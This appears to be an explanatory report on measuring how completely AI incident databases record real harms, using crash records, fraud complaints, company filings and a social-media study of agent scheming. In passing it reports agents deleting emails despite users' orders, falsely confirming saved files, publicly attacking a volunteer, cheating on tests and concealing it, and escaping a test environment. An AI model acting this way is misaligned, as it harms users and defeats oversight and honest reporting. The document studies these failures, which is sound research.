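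The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised it only to 0.20. The researchers also applied a set of rules to each record separately, sorting each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

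This is the most direct published check on the AIID, and the result is poor. But some of the disagreement would have occurred even if the AIID recorded a constant share of collisions, because small counts vary a lot by chance. If California averaged nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the AIID picked up a random 5% of them, the correlation between the monthly counts would be only about 0.36. The AIID also covers other states and Teslas, which the California records do not. And the paper gives the period as 85 months, although January 2019 to February 2025 is 74, so its exact percentages may be unreliable.

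Abraham and colleagues then read the AIID's articles instead of counting them. From the articles they identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival on the state's roads by June 2022, and its departure after the crash in October 2023. They conclude that experts can recover important changes from the database when statistics can't. That may be true, but these experts had already seen the California record, and a fair test would use people who hadn't.

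### Why the minor crashes matter

Minor crashes can reveal a defect before it causes a death. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes of Avride's cars that the regulator identified in Dallas and Austin. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow ones and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Only one crash involved an injury, and it was minor. The regulator opened an investigation in May 2026, and in August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles. Few of those crashes would have been worth an article on their own. TechCrunch and Reuters covered the investigation, so a database built from news reports could have captured the pattern only after the regulator had found it.

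The federal record also has gaps. NHTSA rejected a suggestion that companies report near misses, because of the extra work. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo reported no collisions, so a list of crashes could not include this failure. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's software fix had worked, since most of the reported cases had happened after the fix.

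The reporting rules also changed in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hit the driverless car and caused little damage, unless it was serious in some other way. That should have removed many of the crashes with stationary cars. The total still rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, and would probably have risen further under the old rules. In May 2026 NHTSA was planning to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which could change the criteria again.

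### Driver assistance

For systems that steer and brake but need an attentive driver, such as Tesla's, companies have to report only crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user. Even so, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 Tesla crashes with airbags deployed in the federal data for the first nine months of 2026, or about 317 every three months. Between May and July 2026, the AIID's editors added 18 incidents involving robots and vehicles of every kind. If all 18 had been recent Tesla crashes with airbags deployed, they would have been about 6% of that three-month average.

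For cars with driver assistance, the official list is a weaker reference record than it is for driverless cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that many of these cars can't send crash data to their manufacturer, which may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data will therefore report more crashes than one whose cars don't. Press coverage can also put a crash on the list, because a company that learns of it from the media has to report it, so matching the AIID against this list would tend to overestimate the share of crashes that the news covers.

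Local news can report a fatal crash without anyone knowing that software was driving. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) reported three more deadly crashes in which federal filings listed Tesla's system as engaged, and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. Companies can ask the regulator to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. A newspaper report may therefore contain more about the cause of a particular crash than the public federal file does.

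Neither record can be used to rank companies by safety. NHTSA says that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric", because one crash can produce several reports. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that companies that drive more miles or in harder conditions have more chances to crash.

### Complaints, court cases and breaches

Records of harm outside road traffic are only partial. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for several other kinds of harm and looked for figures elsewhere.

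| Kind of case | AIID entries | Other record |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake investment scams, US, 2025 | 21 | About 4,400 complaints to the FBI about investment fraud that mention AI |
| Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error, US, 2024 | 6 | 2 cases documented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |
| AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms, November 2024 to October 2025 | 2 | 50 breaches in Verizon's data, with or without AI |

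For scams, the FBI has about 200 complaints for every AIID entry. The number of victims is probably much higher, since older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of people who fall for mass-market fraud complain to the government or a consumer body. If that rate applied here, there would have been about 92,000 victims. Dividing the 21 AIID entries by 92,000 would not give a coverage rate, because a single fake advertisement can cheat thousands of people. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the 21 entries describe between 23 and 970,166 victims.

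The FBI's figure also depends on victims realising that AI was involved. FBI officials link synthetic media to a type of cryptocurrency scam that drew about 62,000 complaints in 2025, far more than the 4,400 that mention AI. Some of those victims may have talked to a deepfake without knowing it.

The AIID has more wrongful arrests than the campaigners' list. Both rely on cases that reached court or the press, so neither shows how many wrongful arrests went unnoticed. The AIID may still be a good source for harms that end in a lawsuit. For cyberattacks, Verizon, a telecoms company, compiles records of thousands of breaches from investigators, police and insurers. But its data don't show which attacks on financial firms involved AI, so they can't be used to check the AIID's two entries on such attacks.

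Medical device reports may have the same problem. US manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. But a hospital's report about a faulty scanner may not record whether the AI that reads the images contributed to the fault. A researcher would have to find that out before comparing the reports with a list of AI incidents.

### AI agents that act against their users' wishes

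People who use AI agents often see failures that no newspaper would print. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for such cases on the social network X. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user did not intend. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only against the user's wishes, so many of their cases don't fully meet that definition.

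The researchers searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. They used a cheap language model to discard clearly irrelevant posts and a stronger one to read the rest, including the screenshots, and score each from 0 to 9 for how credible the evidence was. They kept posts that scored at least 5, then merged those about the same event.

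| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

That is about 140 incidents a month, nearly three times as many as the AIID was adding for all kinds of AI in mid-2026. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AIID had only a small fraction of these incidents. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a coding agent falsely confirmed twice that it had saved files to disk, and the user lost the data. These failures matter to anyone considering giving an agent access to their computer, but most did limited, repairable damage.

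The highest score was 8, for an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to a widely used software library. Only 29 incidents scored 7, and 516 of the 698 had the minimum score of 5. Under the scoring rules, a 5 means that scheming or something like it is more likely than a mundane explanation, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful.

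The total is therefore sensitive to small errors. If the stronger model wrongly gave a 5 to one in 200 irrelevant posts, that would produce about 900 reports, more than the 895 it found. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the model on 52 posts, and it agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but 52 posts are far too few to detect an error rate of one in 200. Screenshots can also be fake, and a model that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood its instructions.

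The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first model rose only 1.7-fold, so errors at a constant rate could not explain the trend. Companies released several new agents during those months, so the most likely reason is that many more people were using them. The agents may also have become more prone to this behaviour, or users may have got better at documenting it. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

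X has its own biases. Its users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents are probably over-represented and AI in hospitals or schools is nearly absent. Employees often can't post their company's conversations. A user also has to notice the failure and find it striking enough to share, and the researchers' search terms favoured posts that expressed shock. News values therefore still affect this collection, although the threshold is much lower. The collection is another incomplete list, but it includes many small failures that the AIID lacks.

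### What controlled tests add

Testers decide how many times to run a model and can record every failure, so tests give a failure rate, which the AIID and X do not. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tasks. It counted any action that was outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden as cheating. According to *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit it afterwards.

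A model that tries to cheat in 12.6% of test runs may do so at a different rate in the jobs people give it. Testers look for situations in which cheating is possible and tempting, because they would learn little without them, but such situations may be rare in ordinary use. Ranking models by how often they cheat could even give the opposite order in ordinary use, as in this invented example, in which 1% of everyday tasks offer a tempting shortcut.

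| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats when there is a tempting shortcut | 5% | 50% |
| Cheats on other tasks | 1% | 0.1% |
| Result of a test with a shortcut in every run | 5% | 50% |
| Rate in everyday use | 1.04% | 0.6% |

Model B looks ten times worse in the test but cheats less often in everyday use. Testers could correct for this if they knew how often tempting shortcuts occur in practice, but mostly the developers have that information. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this as a weakness of laboratory research on scheming. They found the reverse on X, where some models mistook real use for a test.

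Tests are a good way to find out whether the failures in a database are flukes. If one user's screenshot shows an agent faking its results, a tester can give the same model a similar task a thousand times. Neither the database nor the tests can establish how many people such behaviour has harmed.

### What companies tell their investors

Listed US companies must tell investors about important risks and can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into 24 types of risk, and found no matching disclosure for half of the incidents.

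A filing counted as covering an incident even if it contained only a general sentence about that kind of risk. For example, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but nothing that fit a change to its search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Under the most generous rule, which accepts a warning about any harm from AI, filings would still not have covered 26% of the incidents.

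The share of incidents with no matching disclosure in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become more open, or they may have started to include a standard list of AI risks. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because after an incident most companies either left the relevant passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about the risk.

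The study can't show how many incidents the databases miss, because it started with incidents in the databases and looked for them in company filings. Measuring that would require looking up company-reported incidents in the AIID, but companies report incidents so rarely that their filings are nearly useless for this. About three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents in the merged databases didn't involve a company that files with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, for instance, was not in the sample.

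Comparing the types of harm in news and filings could also mislead. Both seem to neglect diffuse harms such as damage to public debate, so their agreement is not evidence that either is complete.

### What developers disclose

A developer can sometimes explain a failure that outsiders can only observe. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes to its training had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, and a reporter who had only the chatbot's answers could hardly have found it. The developer holds the logs, the instructions given to the model and its written reasoning, which companies rarely publish because they may contain private or commercially sensitive information.

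In other cases, outsiders may learn of a failure only because the developer discloses it. The Axios article covers an AI system that broke out of a test environment, an incident its developer had made public. It also mentions that Xbow, whose agents look for security holes in clients' systems, had seen similar behaviour in its internal tests. OpenAI's figures on conversations about suicide are another example, since no one could have counted those conversations from news reports.

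Voluntary disclosures are a poor basis for estimating how many failures the databases miss. Once a company has announced a failure, journalists will probably cover it and the AIID can add it, so the databases may have nearly all the failures that developers announce even if they miss many that developers keep to themselves.

### What reporting laws will make public

Laws can force companies to disclose more, but mostly to governments. Of the rules in the table, only the US crash order currently lets outsiders look up individual cases in a file. The other rows are based on Mengesha and colleagues' account of the law in May 2026.

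| Rule | Who has to report | What they report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | Car companies named in the order | Crashes that meet the criteria | Data on each crash, with redactions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No duty to publish the reports |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers only | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | No duty to publish the reports |
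| California | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No duty to publish the reports |
| New York, from 2027 | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No duty to publish the reports |

The EU's rules are the broadest of the new laws because they also cover ordinary companies that use high-risk systems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that companies have between 2 and 15 days to report. But nobody has to combine the reports sent to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

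California's and New York's laws would leave out nearly every incident in this section. A deepfake scam or an agent that deletes someone's files would almost certainly fall below their reporting thresholds. Even a complete set of reports under these laws would cover only the most extreme failures, which are also the ones journalists are most likely to discover on their own.

Confidential reports could still make the public databases more useful. For each type of harm, an authority could publish the percentage of incidents it knows about that also appear in the AIID, without naming any company. Researchers could then correct the AIID's counts much as survey designers do, at least for the types of harm that companies have to report.

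## Adjusting counts for attention and use

Until authorities publish coverage rates, researchers who want to know whether AI is becoming safer have to estimate how much of a rise in recorded incidents comes from wider use and how much from greater attention. The arithmetic is simple, but the accuracy of the result depends on those estimates.

### Three factors in one count

A recorded count is the product of three numbers:

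recorded count = exposure × failures per use × inclusion probability

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in 1,000 goes badly wrong, and one failure in 1,000 reaches the database. That makes 10,000 failures and about 10 records.

The number of records is the product of use, failures per use, and the inclusion probability, so their growth factors also multiply. If records rise fivefold while use triples and the inclusion probability doubles, failures per use have changed by a factor of 5 ÷ (3 × 2) = 0.83, a 17% decrease.

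Without the figures for use and inclusion, the fivefold rise could mean almost anything. Every row of this table fits it.

| Growth in use | Growth in inclusion probability | Failures per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.83 |
| 3 times | none | 1.67 |
| 3 times | halved | 3.33 |
| 10 times | none | 0.5 |
| none | none | 5 |

### Crashes per mile

Crash counts for driverless cars are unusually easy to adjust for use, because companies have to report crashes and the industry publishes estimates of miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues put the miles at about 57 million in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, a 3.3-fold rise. Reported crashes rose only 1.9-fold, from 537 to 1,021. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell by about 42%, from 9.4 to 5.4.

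The 2025 mileage is partly a guess because the industry's figures ended in May. The researchers extended them using Waymo's announcements and its share of the total, which they set at the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using 49% alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% alone would give about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the rate falls whichever estimate is used.

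The fall in the 2025 crash count could depend more on the chance that a crash was included, because the regulator relaxed its reporting rules in June 2025. At the 2024 rate there would have been about 1,760 crashes in 2025, so the new rules would have had to remove more than 700 from the count to explain the whole fall. That seems too many, though they could explain part of it. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each crash count was accurate to within about 10%, which would allow the rule change only a small effect.

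### Chatbots and self-harm

The same researchers tried a much harder case. They compared the conversations in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm with all the conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Relevant conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
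| Harmful conversations (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

By this estimate, the total harm grew while the harm per relevant conversation fell by almost half. (The paper prints the last division the wrong way round, as 3/1.7, although its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

To estimate the number of relevant conversations, Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed 18% of these users were American, then scaled up the result using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gave 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs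 of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that percentage to every week.

They estimated the harmful share from OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By their estimate, 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The calculation needs several assumptions:

- The 0.15%, a figure for ChatGPT from October 2025, holds for every chatbot and for both years.
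- Each of these users has one relevant conversation a week.
- Web traffic is a good guide to how many people use each chatbot.
- Other companies' chatbots respond as ChatGPT's default model does.
- Models from early 2024, for which OpenAI published no results, were as bad as their successor, GPT-4o.
- Models respond to real users as they do in OpenAI's tests.

The first three affect the totals more than the trend. The harmful total is the relevant total multiplied by the share of bad responses, so the number of users mostly cancels out when we divide one by the other. If the 0.15% should have been 0.3% in both years, both totals would double and the 0.56 would stay the same.

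The trend therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes its mental health tests as deliberately challenging and warns that their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so the real number of harmful conversations could be well below 4 million. Such an overestimate wouldn't affect the trend if the tests exaggerated the failure rate equally in both years.

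But according to the addendum, OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which could exaggerate the improvement. Suppose a model fails on a random 10% of prompts and the testers keep only those prompts. A new model that is no better overall would fail on about 10% of them, which looks like a 90% improvement. If OpenAI chose its self-harm conversations in a similar way, some of the fall from 60% to 8% may not be real.

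The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that acceptable responses about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, close to the 80% and 92% that the researchers used for the last five months of 2025. However, KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports that clinicians who reviewed difficult cases found only 52% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o gave, whereas a drop from 60% to 8% would be 87% fewer.

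The next table shows how much the result changes if ChatGPT's bad responses fell by only 52% from August 2025, or if other companies' chatbots didn't improve at all.

| Assumption about August to December 2025 | Harmful share for 2025 | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 33% | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT's bad responses fell by 52% | 43% | 0.71 |
| Other chatbots did not improve | 44% | 0.73 |
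| Both | 49% | 0.82 |

The harmful share falls in every row, so the decrease is more certain than its size. Every row assumes that the tests are a good guide to real conversations.

Yearly totals also don't show changes within 2025. The published assumptions imply roughly 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, over 600,000 in July 2025, and roughly 130,000 again in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

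They describe their confidence as medium. To quantify it, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of relevant conversations by a factor of 1.5. Their program then gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating" (more use, less harm per use), 9.8% to "escalating" (more harm per use) and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". Under these assumptions, the 95% range for the change in harm per conversation is a factor of about 0.18 to 1.7, which includes a substantial increase.

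That range treats errors in the two kinds of estimate as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other. It therefore overstates the effect of errors in user numbers. The researchers chose the factor of two themselves, so whether the range allows enough for the weakness of the tests is a matter of judgement.

The AIID hardly affects the estimate, because its entries serve only as a minimum, and that minimum is far below the estimate in both years. Mengesha and colleagues note that the minimum also rose, in line with their estimate. But one of the entries behind the rise was about OpenAI's statement on suicidal users, which also supplied data for the estimate, so the agreement is partly circular.

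### Do stable biases cancel?

Stable biases cancel when researchers compare two periods using the same method, so Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals. But journalists' interest can change even when the method doesn't. Coverage of cyclists' deaths in London rose from 6% to 78%, although researchers searched the same newspaper's archive throughout.

The self-harm estimates also imply that the inclusion probability rose, in this case 3.6-fold, because AIID entries rose sixfold and harmful conversations only 1.7-fold. Someone who assumed it was stable would have divided the sixfold rise in entries by the threefold rise in conversations and concluded that chatbots had become twice as harmful per conversation, when the estimate is that harm per conversation nearly halved. If we count only entries about individual people (two in 2024 and six in 2025), the inclusion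 probability rose 1.8-fold, but with so few entries that rise could easily be chance.

Attention to AI has probably changed over time, and the databases themselves can increase it. Abraham and colleagues describe an AIID blog post from early 2026 that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline presented this as a study's finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Readers may then have become more likely to notice deepfake scams and submit them to the AIID.

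### Measuring attention

Abraham and colleagues tried to separate attention from risk in the AIID's 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured attention by how often people searched Google for "deepfake". Their proxy for use was the number of stars, or public bookmarks, that eight deepfake programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved each star's weight every two years to allow for old programs falling out of use.

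The AIID had more incidents in months with more searches, after adjusting for use and the general trend. An increase in searches of one standard deviation, or about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale, was associated with 88% more incidents. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15% fewer incidents to four times as many.

Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret. Searches may lead people to report more deepfakes, but a famous deepfake, such as the one of Taylor Swift in January 2024, also makes people search. If harmful deepfakes increased and searches rose as a result, adjusting for searches would wrongly remove part of that real increase.

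The measure of use is a bigger problem. From February to September 2025 the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the whole period. Yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average, because the programs had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky per use or stars had simply grown faster than incidents. Stars mainly show programmers' interest, so a pupil who makes a fake nude picture with a phone app adds to the incident count without adding a star.

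Adjustment can also move the date of a change. Recorded deepfake incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the main adjusted analysis puts the jump in risk in March 2022 and finds no recovery afterwards. A more detailed version puts the jump in January 2023 and shows risk returning to near average by February 2025. The researchers prefer the simpler version because it appears under a wider range of settings. They still found a lasting rise when they tried different half-lives for the stars, but this test can't show whether stars measure use.

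### When failures stop being news

AI failures may also become less likely to be included in the AIID as they become familiar. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says this effect on the database's count is probably much stronger than the opposite effect of public attention.

It tries to measure failures per use by dividing an incident index by a usage index. The incident index combines the AIID's generative AI incidents, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and it rose 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025. The usage index, made from user numbers, messages, computing volume and companies' spending on AI models, rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

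To test this result, the analysts removed each data series in turn, then each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions, and they attribute the exception mainly to missing data for 2023. This is good evidence that no single series produced the result. But every version assumes that a similar share of failures became visible each year. If that share had dropped to about a fifth, failures per use would not have fallen.

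A fivefold drop would be large, though the London newspaper's coverage rose by a larger factor. The drop would have to affect lawsuits and company disclosures as well as news. Counts of lawsuits and disclosures have their own biases. For example, a company that improves its detection will disclose more violations even if its users behave no worse.

The size of the decline also depends on the measure of use. AIID incidents roughly doubled while companies' spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only 12%. That comparison covers one year instead of two, and better detection may have hidden some improvement. Still, the two estimates would justify very different insurance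 premiums.

Attention and familiarity could easily affect the reporting of different failures in opposite ways. Suppose the chance of being recorded in the database rises from 50% to 90% for deaths and falls from 0.2% to 0.1% for minor failures. With 10 deaths and 10,000 minor failures each year, the database would go from about 25 records to 19, even though the number of failures stayed the same. A single correction for media attention would be wrong for both groups.

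### Weighting by inclusion probability

Researchers can deal with that problem by weighting each type separately, as survey designers do. In the example, the estimated number of failures is 5 ÷ 0.5 + 20 ÷ 0.002 = 10,010 in the first year and 9 ÷ 0.9 + 10 ÷ 0.001 = 10,010 in the second.

For real failures, researchers would have to estimate the probability that a failure enters the database by checking the database against a fuller record. If the real probability is half their estimate, the real number of failures is twice what they calculate. The six individual self-harm cases from 2025 would each represent about 670,000 conversations, so a seventh case would add about 670,000 to the total.

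The probabilities also go out of date. Applying the London newspaper's 1992–1994 coverage rate to the 31 cyclists' deaths it reported in 2010–2012 would give an estimate of about 530 deaths, but the police recorded 40.

Applying the probability that one type of failure is recorded to a different type is also risky. Researchers could use crash reports to estimate what share of driverless-car deaths reaches the AIID, but that share would be far too high for biased loan decisions. Weighting is most trustworthy for failures that already have a good reference record, and researchers need it least for those failures.

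### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Researchers can calculate the full range of answers that fit the data instead of guessing the missing probabilities. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends this approach for AI incident databases, using bounds named after the economist Charles Manski. The bounds widen as more incidents go unreported.

Suppose 30% of the failures recorded in a database are severe. The share of unreported failures that are severe could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

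| Share of failures unreported | Lowest possible severe share | Highest possible severe share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 37% |
| 50% | 15% | 65% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 99.3% |

The bounds are narrow enough to be useful if 10% of failures are missing, but almost uninformative if 99% are. For many AI harms, even 1% coverage would be good.

Good evidence supports the assumption that severe failures are at least as likely as others to be reported. If it holds, their true share can't be higher than their share of the database, and the last row narrows to 0.3% to 30%. This range is still wide, but it rules out most failures being severe.

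The same reasoning applies to trends. AIID incidents rose by a factor of 1.55 from 2024 to 2025. If we assume that the inclusion probability at most doubled or halved, the number of failures changed by a factor between 0.78 and 3.1.

Sensitivity analysis starts from the conclusion and asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn it. The fivefold fall in visibility that would cancel the decline in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is an example. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests another test, the E-value, for comparisons between groups. It measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a difference completely:

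E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the ratio of the two groups' rates. If AI agents that act without approval have twice as many recorded harms per use as agents that ask first, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To explain the whole difference, a hidden factor, such as riskier tasks, would have to be at least 3.4 times as common among the agents that act without approval and make harm at least 3.4 times as likely.

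That test is wrong for a database built from news, where coverage is uneven. It is more useful to examine the ratio of inclusion probabilities, which is how many times likelier one kind of failure is to enter the database than another. If journalists were only twice as likely to report a failure when the agent acted without approval, coverage could account for the whole difference.

Sometimes the most accurate answer is that there is no answer. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give a trend if the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100 and experts can't narrow it. They also declined in three of their other cases:

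- For deepfake investment scams, complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose about 1.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, but nobody knows how many times scammers tried.
- For wrongful arrests, the researchers had to extrapolate police use of facial recognition from surveys that ended in 2020.
- For cyberattacks, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

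### Failures that nobody reports

All these methods require a failure to have some chance of being recorded, because if it has none, any number of failures could have occurred without appearing in the database. If a type of failure has an inclusion probability of 0.2% and no records in the database, it could still have occurred up to about 1,500 times (at 95% confidence).

If a kind of failure is never reported, weighting means dividing a count of zero by a reporting probability of zero. Multiplying the count by a larger correction for attention still gives zero, and capture–recapture fails because no list contains any of the cases. Bounds remain valid because, without outside information, they set no upper limit on the number of failures. A sensitivity analysis can include an assumed number of unreported failures, but the database can't show whether that number is realistic.

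This problem probably affects gradual harms most, such as children's dependence on chatbots. A database may contain a few extreme cases, but we can't use them to estimate how common milder cases are.

For harms that are too private or diffuse to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. One survey they cite, from spring 2025, found that 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions and 12% used them for emotional support. The survey didn't measure harm, but repeating it with questions about dependence could reveal a trend that counts of news stories would not show.
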